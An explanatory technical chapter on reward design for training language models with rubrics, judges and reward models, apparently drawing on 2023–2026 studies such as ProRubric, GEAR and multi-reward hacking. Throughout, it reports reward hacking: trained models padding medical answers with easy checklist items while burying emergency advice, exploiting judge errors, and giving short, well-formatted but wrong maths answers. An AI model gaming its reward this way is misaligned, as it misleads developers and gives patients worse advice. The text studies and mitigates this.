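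## Training a medical assistant on a checklist: adding criteria or requiring them together

The drug search went wrong because its predictors were unreliable for unfamiliar molecules. A program can also go wrong because of the rule that combines the predictions, even when each prediction is reasonable. Experiments in training language models to answer medical questions show how this happens.

### How a checklist becomes a reward

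Reinforcement learning works well for mathematics and programming because software can check the answers, but software can't check advice about neck pain after a car accident. Researchers therefore write a rubric for each question, a checklist of criteria that a good answer should meet. A second language model, the judge, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines the resulting reward as a weighted sum of the scores for the criteria.

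Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave an early version of the method. Each question had 7 to 20 criteria, with a weight of 1.0 for essential ones, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. If s is 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 otherwise, the reward is:

(w₁s₁ + … + wₘsₘ) / (w₁ + … + wₘ)

During training, the model writes several answers to each question, and the training algorithm makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. A model's average reward is therefore a weighted expected sum, in which each prediction is the probability that the model's answer meets a criterion. (If the judge gives graded scores instead, criteria with equal weights can still have unequal influence, as *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out.)

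Gunjal and colleagues also had the judge read the whole checklist and give each answer a single mark from 1 to 10. This worked best overall, although a weighted sum makes it easier to see why an answer scored well.

### Higher scores, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the effect of training a model on the sum. It trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on medical questions and evaluated the model on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations.

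The researchers used two measures, both out of 100. Rubric coverage scores the answer on detailed criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the criteria used in training. Appropriateness scores it on separate criteria that doctors wrote and the researchers kept out of training. These criteria cover whether the answer gets the main decision right for the person, such as whether it clearly says that they need emergency care.

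Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. This pattern held in all three training runs, and appropriateness also fell for a model with 8 billion parameters, from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the training and tested the model along the way, appropriateness had already dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 after 50 of the 300 steps.

The answers also became about four times as long. One test message was just "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that message, one of which was not to bury the emergency referral in a wordy answer. In another case, the advice to call 911 came more than 2,000 characters into the reply.

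Judges that saw no criteria also preferred the original model's medical answers. Among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the original model 66% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna 94%.

### Why the sum favours easy criteria

One training question came from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing urgent warning signs is worth 10 points, saying that the pain followed a car accident is worth 8, and describing whiplash or muscle strain is worth 7. An answer that omits the warning signs but meets the other two criteria gains 15 points, more than the 10 it misses, even though 8 of the 15 are for telling the patient something they already know.

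This is compensation, and it leads training to favour criteria that are easy to meet. Under the sum, raising the probability of meeting a criterion by one percentage point adds the same reward however hard the criterion is to meet. A small model doesn't reliably have the medical reasoning needed to recognise an emergency, but mentioning whiplash takes almost none, so the model raises its reward faster by adding such details.

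The researchers checked this incentive before any training. They edited the original model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the 100-point reward changed. Naming a checklist item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, no more than the change from simple rewording. Recommending an unnecessary and risky test made almost no difference, because the checklist had no criterion against it.

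### Requiring criteria together

The researchers' alternative, ProRubric, divides each checklist into two to five groups before training. A group adds its full weight to the reward if the answer meets all of its criteria, and nothing otherwise. Each criterion scores 1 if met and 0 if not, a group's score is the product of its criteria's scores, and the reward is the weighted sum of the group scores.

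A group's average verdict is therefore the joint probability of meeting all its criteria, whether or not they are independent.

For the car accident question, the four groups cover recognising the emergency (59 points), explaining possible causes (118), describing the examination and tests (36) and communicating clearly (20). ProRubric rewrites each group as a short paragraph that ends with a failure clause. For example, an answer fails the emergency group if it presents the situation as non-urgent. The judge uses the paragraph to give one verdict for the group.

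To see how this changes the incentive, suppose the criteria are independent after all, and let pᵢ be the probability of meeting criterion i. If W is the group's share of the total weight, the derivative of the expected reward is:

∂E[reward]/∂pᵢ = W × the product of the other probabilities in the group

For example, a group might have a quarter of the total weight and three equally weighted criteria. The model might meet the first, a clear emergency referral, 20% of the time, and the two easier ones 90% of the time.

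| Criterion | Probability of meeting it | Derivative under the sum | Derivative under grouping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency referral | 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.203 |
| Each easier criterion | 0.90 | 0.083 | 0.045 |

Grouping makes improvement on the referral worth 4.5 times as much as improvement on an easier criterion. But if the model met each of the three criteria only 20% of the time, each derivative would be 0.01, about an eighth of its value under the sum. Grouping therefore gives the model a strong incentive to finish a nearly complete group but very little incentive to start on one whose criteria it usually fails.

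The researchers also tested simpler changes. In one, they kept the original wording of every criterion and only told the judge that all the criteria in a group must hold. In another, they used a single overall mark for the checklist, like the one Gunjal and colleagues tried.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length, characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
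| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Grouping the original criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost under the sum, which is good evidence that the combination rule caused part of the loss. ProRubric recovered 10.8 points and had higher coverage than the sum, but its appropriateness was still 17.3 points below the original model's.

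### Testing other explanations

Length alone can't explain the difference in appropriateness between the rewards. When the researchers halved the maximum length of an answer and trained on the sum again, the answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose only to 27.1. The model trained on one overall mark gave much longer answers than these and scored almost 10 points higher. The test doesn't show that length is harmless, though, because even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the original model's.

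Adjusting the sum didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weights of critical criteria, removed duplicate and formatting criteria, and added a penalty for needless tests. Training on this sum gave an appropriateness of 25.3.

A KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's answers move away from those of the original model, had a larger effect:

| Strength of penalty | Sum: appropriateness | Sum: coverage | ProRubric: appropriateness | ProRubric: coverage |
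| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 26.0 | 32.1 | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 0.005 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 36.9 | 30.2 |
| 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 53.6 | 28.4 |

With the sum, the penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning. ProRubric offers a better compromise with a penalty of 0.01. The model keeps almost half of its gain in coverage and loses only 6.1 points of appropriateness.

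The choice of judge changed the size of the effect but not its direction. The training reward came from a model in the Doubao family, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the main scores. When another Doubao model did the scoring, training on the sum raised coverage by 17.7 points instead of 5.5 and lowered appropriateness by only 8.2, probably in part because the model had learned what Doubao judges accept. For appropriateness, GPT-5.6-luna, from a third family, gave the original model 33.7, the model trained on the sum 14.4, and ProRubric 20.3.

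Surprisingly, ordinary fine-tuning worked better than either reward for open-ended medical advice. The researchers trained the model to imitate example answers from the same collection of rubrics, each chosen as the best of six by its rubric score. The resulting model scored 66.3 for appropriateness, higher than the original model, and had about the same coverage as ProRubric. It did worse on exam questions, scoring 59.5 on a medical test where ProRubric scored 65.1.

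### Problems that grouping doesn't solve

The researchers attribute the rest of the damage to the scores still being added across groups. In the car accident example, an answer that fails to recognise the emergency can still earn 174 of 233 points. Explaining possible causes is also worth twice as much as recognising the emergency, because each group's weight is the total weight of its criteria.

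This explanation is incomplete, because the version with a single group had nothing left to add up and still reached only 36.9. Another cause may be what the criteria leave out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) had already reported a similar reversal. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained medical model on 85.8% of questions, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. In the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out.

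*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also supports this explanation with an experiment that added one criterion to every checklist. The criterion was that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 under the sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 under ProRubric, and coverage did not fall. Under the sum, adding this criterion helped almost as much as regrouping the old ones. However, the new criterion closely resembles the doctors' criteria used in the test, so some of the gain may come from training on something so similar.

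*MetaRubric* (2026) describes a method that revises the criteria and their weights as the model learns. Keeping both fixed lowered the model's score on a difficult set of HealthBench questions by 3.17 points.

The effect also depends on the subject. On a general measure of appropriateness, training on the sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. Long answers can be useful on questions that ask for a broad survey of research, where the model trained on the sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric scored 61.1.

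### Discounting credit that depends on another criterion

Some criteria matter only if the answer meets another one first. One checklist item might be "explains that a potassium level of 3.9 is normal", and another "concludes that low potassium is unlikely to be the main cause". The conclusion deserves little credit if the answer is wrong about the test result.

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GEAR for criteria that depend on other criteria. Before training, a language model draws a graph with an arrow from each prerequisite to the criterion that depends on it. The judge gives each criterion a probability instead of a yes or no. GEAR then lowers a criterion's probability if its prerequisite has probably failed.

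The amount depends on a retention factor λ, the share of the child's probability that remains if the parent fails. λ is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the parent determines whether the child applies. For example, a penalty for recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy should count only if the patient is pregnant.

If the parent holds with probability q and the judge gives the child a score of p, the child's adjusted probability is:

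p × (q + (1 − q)λ)

The child keeps its full score if the parent holds, which has probability q, and only a share λ of it if the parent fails. Suppose the judge gives the potassium explanation (the parent) a probability of 0.3 and the conclusion (the child) 0.9, and the prerequisite is strong, with λ = 0.2. The conclusion's adjusted probability is then 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.396.

If a child has several parents, GEAR multiplies the score by one such factor for each parent. The result is exact if the parents are independent and approximate otherwise. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted probabilities.

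The formula treats 0.9 as the conclusion's probability when the explanation is correct. If the judge has already lowered the conclusion's score because the explanation is wrong, GEAR discounts it twice for the same mistake.

Hard gating is a harsher option that gives the child no credit if the parent fails. The table compares the three rules when parent and child have equal weight and the child's score is 0.9. In the table, hard gating counts the parent as failed when the parent's probability is below 0.5.

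| Parent's probability | Plain sum | Hard gating | GEAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0.600 | 0.150 | 0.348 |
| 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.225 | 0.477 |
| 0.55 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.563 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.864 |

As in Space Traders, a small error near the threshold has a large effect under hard gating. If the judge scores the parent 0.45 instead of 0.55, the reward falls by 0.5, compared with less than 0.09 under GEAR.

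Lv and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with each rule and tested them on medical, writing and legal tasks. Each figure is an average of three training runs:

| Rule | Medical score, Qwen | Average of three tasks, Qwen | Average of three tasks, Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sum | 56.7 | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 54.6 | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 62.9 | 72.6 | 73.9 |

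Using the right prerequisites matters. When Lv and colleagues rearranged the arrows at random, the medical score was 55.8, slightly below the plain sum's. They also wrote each prerequisite into the text of the child criterion and used the plain sum. Averaged over both models, this scored 70.2, compared with 66.5 for the original criteria and 73.3 for GEAR, so better wording alone achieved more than half of GEAR's advantage.

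### Why grouping helped and hard gating hurt

Both ProRubric and hard gating withhold credit when an answer misses something important. ProRubric did better than the plain sum, but hard gating did worse than the sum on every task with both models.

Hard gating still gives separate points for each criterion that has no prerequisite, so a model can collect points by meeting the easy ones, whereas ProRubric gives points only for groups of criteria. Strictness doesn't seem to explain why ProRubric worked, because partial credit for each group and one overall mark gave about the same appropriateness. No criterion earns a fixed number of points of its own in any of these versions.

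Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, offer another alternative to adding up a fixed amount for each criterion. They treat the pattern of verdicts as evidence of one underlying quality, much as examiners use a student's answers to estimate ability. On hard medical and science criteria, this improved scores by 2.8 to 5.6 points. The method assumes that all the criteria measure the same quality, which is doubtful if some test medical judgment and others test whether the answer mentions whiplash.

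Hard gating is also very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. On 300 human-labelled cases, it kept 23% of the credit that answers had earned for criteria whose prerequisites were met, while GEAR kept 65%.

Another test by Lv and colleagues suggests that much of hard gating's poor performance came from using yes-or-no verdicts. They made GEAR's discounts far harsher: a child kept 13% of its probability when a weak prerequisite failed and less than 1% when a strong one failed. This is close to hard gating but still uses the judge's probabilities. With it, Qwen's average score was 68.0, compared with 66.4 for the plain sum and 64.0 for hard gating.

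ProRubric also uses yes-or-no verdicts, but the judge gives only one for each group of criteria. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that an answer meets, and its errors are independent. If a program multiplied separate verdicts on eight criteria, an answer that met all eight would lose the group's credit 34% of the time. With a single verdict for the group, errors don't accumulate in the same way.

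A single verdict may instead be too lenient. Mahmoud and colleagues studied 53,447 cases in which a judge gave credit that three stronger judges all refused. In about a third of them, the criterion required two things and the judge accepted an answer with only one. So ProRubric is probably less strict in practice than its formula suggests.

Strict rules can also leave a model with too little to learn from. The training algorithm compares answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing from a question if all its answers get the same reward. With a single group per checklist, this happened for about two thirds of questions. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) describes the same problem with rewards that can only be 0 or 1.

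An all-or-nothing reward can still work if complete success is the goal. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), a model trained on complex instructions scored 58.1 when it earned a reward only for meeting every criterion, and 53.6 when it earned a share of the reward for each criterion it met. The researchers suggest that the strict reward did better because the benchmarks also measure complete success.

The studies of ProRubric and GEAR also measured different things. Lv and colleagues scored the trained models on the same kind of rubric used in training, and this measure is closest to coverage. They may therefore have missed an improvement in appropriateness from hard gating. But the choice of measure can't explain the whole disagreement, because grouping the original criteria also raised coverage.

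Some systems use a hard veto only for serious errors. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which covers questions about images, an answer that makes a listed mistake loses its credit for the other criteria and for the final answer. A veto like this requires an accurate judge and a correct checklist. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes one way to test the checklist. If a known good answer fails any essential criterion, the checklist contains a mistake.

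### Evaluation by model judges

Training on a checklist can also teach a model to exploit the judge's errors, much as picking the top-scoring molecules favours overrated ones (the optimizer's curse). Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge newly counted as met by a medical model. When the training judge was weak, the share of these that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

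Language models also provided the main test scores for both ProRubric and GEAR, so some of the reported gains could come from judging errors. On answers doctors had labelled, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with the doctors was 0.62, where 1 is perfect, close to the 0.65 between doctors. On complex answers, its agreement with them was only 0.45, compared with 0.57 between doctors. That is a concern because the training made answers much longer.

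In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers by Lv and colleagues, raters preferred GEAR's answers to the plain sum's in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties. But the raters were judging how well the answers followed the rubric, and neither study had doctors compare the trained models' answers.

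## Several judges and reward models: unequal scales and correlated scores

Many judges give graded scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. A criterion's influence on the total then depends on both its weight and how confidently the judge scores it.

A common graded score is the log of the judge's probability of answering "yes" minus the log of its probability of answering "no". The score is positive when "yes" is more likely, and it has no upper limit. A judge might typically give +10 or −10 for "tells the patient to see a doctor", which is easy to check, but only +2 or −2 for "is suitably cautious".

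*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* defines a criterion's reward gain as the average score of answers that meet it minus the average score of answers that don't. The first criterion above has a gain of 20 and the second a gain of 4, so with equal weights the first has five times as much influence on the total.

### How the worse answer can win

Suppose answer A meets both criteria and answer B meets only the first, so A should rank higher. On the first criterion, the judge gives A a score 3 points below the usual level for answers that meet it, and gives B a score 3 points above that level.

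| | See a doctor | Suitably cautious | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 7 | 2 | 4.5 |
| B | 13 | −2 | 5.5 |

B wins by 1 point. To see why, write each score as a + ΔY + ε. Here a is the average score of answers that miss the criterion, Δ is the gain, Y is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise, and ε is the residual, meaning whatever is left over. If there are K criteria, A meets S_A of them, B meets S_B, and the average gain is Δ̄, then A's lead over B is the sum of three terms:

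- **True signal:** Δ̄(S_A − S_B)/K
- **Imbalance:** Σ(Δₖ − Δ̄)(Y_Ak − Y_Bk)/K
- **Residual:** Σ(ε_Ak − ε_Bk)/K

In the example, the average gain is 12, so the true signal is 12/2 = 6. The only criterion that separates the answers has a gain of 4, so the imbalance is (4 − 12)/2 = −4. The residual is (−3 − 3)/2 = −3. The total is 6 − 4 − 3 = −1, so A loses by 1. If both gains had been 12 and the residuals the same, A would have won by 3.

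With two criteria, unequal gains can't put B ahead of A unless the residuals also favor B, because A's extra criterion always adds to its score. With three criteria, B will normally score higher if A meets two with gains of 4 each and B meets only the third, with a gain of 20.

The researchers tested this with Mistral-7B, a fairly small open model, as the judge, on a dataset with correct labels for every criterion. The raw scores ranked 99.0% of 598 pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better answer, but only 86.4% of 671 pairs when it favoured the worse one.

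### Why equalising the gains backfired

Putting the scores on a common scale made the judge's rankings less accurate. The researchers subtracted *a* from each score and divided by the gain, so that answers averaged 0 when they missed a criterion and 1 when they met it. They did this using the true labels, which a real training run wouldn't have. The share of answer groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. With a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, it fell from 84.9% to 79.1%.

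Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the residuals. Suppose A, which still meets both criteria, scores 10 and −1, while answer C, which meets only the second, scores −10 and 5. The judge has again made errors of 3 points, this time on the criterion with the small gain. The raw averages are 4.5 and −2.5, so A wins. After the repair, A has 1 and 0.25, while C has 0 and 1.75, so C wins with an average of 0.875 to A's 0.625.

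A small gain can be a sign that the judge is bad at assessing the criterion. In that case, it makes sense for the criterion to have less influence, even though nobody chose this.

Importance weights don't remove the problem, because a criterion's influence is its weight times its gain. The dataset's weights, 3 for strict requirements and 1 for softer ones, lowered the share of fully correct rankings in four of ten comparisons and left it unchanged in two. Weights learned from labelled examples raised that share in nine of the ten, mostly by small amounts.

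### Clipping extreme scores

The paper's alternative is to limit how much any single score can contribute:

1. Collect the judge's scores for all answers to one question on all criteria.
2. Split them into a low cluster and a high cluster, choosing the split that leaves the scores closest to their cluster's median.
3. Replace any score below the lower median with that median, and any score above the upper median with the upper one.
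4. Average the results.

If the two medians in the first example were −8 and 8, B's score of 13 would become 8, and A would win by 4.5 to 3. The method needs no labels and keeps the differences between moderate scores.

Clipping raised Mistral's share of fully correct rankings from 75.3% to 77.2%, or eight more groups out of 417. Among the pairs where imbalance favoured the worse answer, accuracy rose only from 86.4% to 88.5%, so most of those errors remained. Capping only the high scores worked almost as well, ranking 1,004 of 1,964 groups correctly over both judges and two datasets, compared with 1,007 for clipping at both ends.

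### Verdicts, probabilities and raw scores

The same paper compared clipping with simpler ways to use a judge's output. The table gives the percentage of fully correct rankings. The second dataset has six answers and 16 criteria per question, so getting the whole order right is much harder.

| Scores the program averages | Mistral, first dataset | Mistral, second dataset | Qwen, first dataset | Qwen, second dataset |
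| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes-or-no verdicts | 31.4 | 2.3 | 62.8 | 17.2 |
| Probabilities of "yes" | 74.6 | 13.5 | 85.1 | 36.1 |
| Raw scores | 75.3 | 14.9 | 84.9 | 37.0 |
| Clipped scores | 77.2 | 16.1 | 85.4 | 42.1 |

Verdicts do badly here partly because they produce many ties, and a tie between unequal answers counts as a mistake. The gap between verdicts and raw scores is much smaller when the aim is only to find the best answer. On the first dataset, Qwen's verdicts found it 95.0% of the time and its raw scores 96.2%.

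Calibrated probabilities are the right quantity to add, as in the courier's sum. But 94% of Mistral's probabilities on the first dataset were above 0.98 or below 0.02, so adding them did little more than count verdicts and break ties. The average probability was only 0.71 higher for answers that met a criterion than for those that didn't, which suggests that many of the near-certain judgments were wrong.

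A better judge helped more than clipping did. On the first dataset, replacing Mistral with Qwen raised the result for raw scores by 9.6 points, five times the gain from clipping Mistral's scores.

The differences were larger when the researchers used the scores to train a writing model. On a benchmark scored from 10 to 100, the untrained model got 43.3. Training on raw scores raised this to 45.8, probabilities to 48.5 and clipped scores to 52.2, averaged over three runs. Probabilities beat raw scores, although they had ranked answers slightly less accurately in three of the four columns above. Ranking accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore an imperfect guide to how well a reward works in training. Another model scored the benchmark, so these results don't show that human readers would notice the same improvement.

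### Verdicts as evidence of one quality

Yazdani and colleagues, who treat verdicts as evidence of one underlying quality instead of adding up points, use item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each answer has an unknown quality z, and each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the criterion separates good answers from bad ones. The probability of meeting the criterion is:

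Φ(a(z − b))

Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when z = b. A small neural network predicts a and b from the text of the question and criterion and keeps learning from new verdicts. The reward is the value of z that best explains the answer's verdicts, given that most answers are near average.

Suppose quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, each with a discrimination of 1. An average answer meets them 84%, 50% and 16% of the time. Answer A meets only the two easier criteria, and answer B meets only the two harder ones. A plain count gives both two points, but A's estimated quality is 0.34 and B's is 0.25, because a fairly good answer would rarely miss the easiest criterion.

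Surprising verdicts have the most influence. If an answer of a given quality has a 10% chance of meeting a criterion, meeting it pushes the estimate up nine times as strongly as missing it pushes it down. That is useful if the judge is right, but a mistaken "yes" on a very hard criterion could make the estimate much too high.

In simulations of judging errors, the method preserved the correct training signal better than a plain count when the errors fell on particular criteria. The plain count was slightly better when errors were spread evenly over all criteria, or when the judge was too lenient towards long answers.

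In training, the method raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 points for a model with 4 billion parameters, compared with adding up points. It made almost no difference for two other models, lowering one score by 0.2 points and raising the other by 0.1, and each result comes from a single training run. Its clearer benefit is that it matched the scores of ordinary training while judging only half of the criteria, by choosing the most informative ones.

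The method assumes that verdicts are independent once the answer's quality is known. Yazdani and colleagues found that estimated quality explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of verdicts. The rest was concentrated among criteria with similar wording. If two checklist items are nearly the same, the method counts one piece of evidence twice.

### A sum that means "good on every property"

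For properties such as helpfulness, developers often use a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. A standard version assumes that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is the reward and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Only differences between rewards have meaning, so a reward of 3 for helpfulness can't be compared directly with a reward of 3 for harmlessness.

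Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed an early solution. They call an answer good on a property if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. The probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), and the training reward is the sum of its logarithms over the properties:

u = log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + … + log σ(rₘ − rₘ,ref)

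As in the driving planner, adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying. If the judgments on different properties are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on all of them.

For example, one answer might have a 0.9 probability of being good on each of two properties, while another has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. The raw rewards are log-odds, and their sum is the same for both answers because the odds multiply to 81 in each case (9 × 9 and 0.818 × 99). The joint probabilities are 0.81 and 0.446, so the transformed reward favours the balanced answer.

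The logarithm also suits training with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. With a penalty of strength 1, the ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^u. This is the same distribution as you get by sampling answers from the original model and keeping each one with the probability that it is good on every property.

The transformation also reduces the incentive to raise scores that are already very high. The raw reward multiplies the probability of an answer with a 0.999 chance of beating the reference by ten times as much as that of an answer with a 0.99 chance. With the transformed reward, it is only 1.01 times as much.

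The independence assumption applies to judgments of the same answer to the same question. It would fail if some raters were strict about everything and others lenient about everything. Wang and colleagues used a refusal such as "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness, and a high percentile of the original model's own scores as the reference for helpfulness. Lowering the reference for one property makes it easier to satisfy and shifts training towards the other, so the choice of references partly determines how much weight each property gets.

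In the experiments, an answer counted as a win only if it beat the original model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on the transformed sum gave a higher win rate than training on the best of nine weighted sums, whether the training changed the model a little or a lot. But the larger model that judged the results had learned from the same human preferences as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. In separate experiments that trained on one property at a time, the transformation also reduced habits that the reward models overrated, such as formatting answers as lists.

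### Correlated rewards and overoptimisation

Pushing a reward too high can make answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) extended the question to combined rewards. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a real reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other text measures as a proxy for true quality.

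Training on either reward alone raised quality up to a turning point, which the researchers call a proxy point, and then lowered it. When they fitted a surface to quality as a function of both rewards, the surface peaked at different reward values from the proxy points found for each reward alone.

An invented example shows how correlation can cause this. Suppose both rewards start at 0 and the same stock phrases increase both, so raising either one by 1 also raises the other by 0.5. Quality is highest when the two rewards add up to 3. Training on the first alone reaches the best quality at (2, 1), and training on the second alone at (1, 2). A developer who combined the separate turning points would aim for (2, 2), which adds up to 4 and is too high, when the right target is (1.5, 1.5).

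Their remedy gives each reward a target instead of a fixed weight. In the best version, the model stays as close as possible to the original while both rewards reach their targets. A reward's weight rises when the reward is below its target, falls when it is above, and can become negative. This gave better quality than fixed weights and held up better when training lasted three times as long. Raising or lowering the targets by 10% gave worse results, and targets from the joint peak worked better than targets from the separate peaks.

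The study didn't vary the correlation while holding everything else fixed, so it can't show how much of the shift the correlation caused. It also used only two rewards, and finding the targets required some access to the true measure of quality.

### When the easy reward takes over

A combined reward can fail even if each part measures exactly what it should, as Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model on mathematics problems with equal rewards for being correct, using the right format and keeping within a length limit. In five training steps, the model learned to give short, correctly formatted answers that were wrong, and the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the reward for correctness fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

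*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a simple model. Suppose a guess is always short and is correct 10% of the time, so it earns an average of 1.1 when both rewards count equally. A careful solution is correct 91% of the time but short only 10% of the time, so it earns 1.01. The sum favours guessing because a guess earns the point for shortness more reliably than a careful solution earns the point for correctness.

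Reducing the weight on shortness to a tenth of the total would reverse this comparison, but the training algorithm can cancel the change because it divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation. If all eight attempts at a hard problem are wrong, four short and four long, training reinforces the short ones equally strongly whether the weight on shortness is 0.1 or 0.5.

The paper's own method, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), gives no reward for a wrong answer, half reward for a correct long one and full reward for a correct short one. The table shows the results for a model with 4 billion parameters.

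| Training reward | Problems solved in four attempts | Average length, tokens | Answers both correct and short |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
| Equal sum | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 | 20.0% |
| Reward only if correct and short | 21.9% | 9 | 20.5% |
| Learned constraint weights | 22.2% | 9 | 20.6% |
| TAG | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

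The fourth row rewards only answers that are both correct and short, yet TAG produced more of them. Before training, only 0.3% of the model's answers met both conditions, so the strict reward gave it little to learn from, and guessing was probably the quickest way to earn anything. TAG's half credit let the model learn to solve the problems first and shorten its solutions later. The joint probability can therefore be a poor training signal even when it is the right goal.

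The fifth row shows Moskovitz and colleagues' method adapted to different rewards and a different training algorithm, so it isn't a direct test of the original. TAG requires one reward to have priority. Li and colleagues choose that reward by training briefly on each one alone and taking the one that changes the model least. This method picked correctness in every test, but they acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee a good reward.

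Yuan and colleagues instead adjust the weights during training, raising them for rewards that are low, unstable or no longer improving. Average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks was 55.9% before training. It fell to 37.5% after training with equal weights and rose to 60.7% with adaptive weights. The plain average of accuracy, format and length was higher with equal weights, at 75.4 against 66.8, but that average doesn't reflect how much more a correct answer matters.

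Adaptive weights made much less difference when the rewards were highly correlated. With scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence from a single reward model, the average rose only from 78.9 to 79.5. Yuan and colleagues explain that the three scores mostly improved together, which left little imbalance to correct.

Scores can also rise together because they share an error. In this experiment, the same reward model supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, so a higher test score could mean either that the answer was better or that the model overrated it.

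Averaging several reward models reduces only the errors they don't share. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* describes a version of this with five models that start from the same pretrained network and differ only in their random seeds. Averaging five models would reduce the typical error by 55% if their errors were independent, but by only 23% if the correlation between their errors were 0.5.

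*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also points out that a measured correlation between a reward and true quality covers only behaviour that the original model shows. Without further assumptions, behaviour that it never shows could be arbitrarily bad and the correlation would be the same. Developers therefore need to measure the correlation again on the trained model's own answers.
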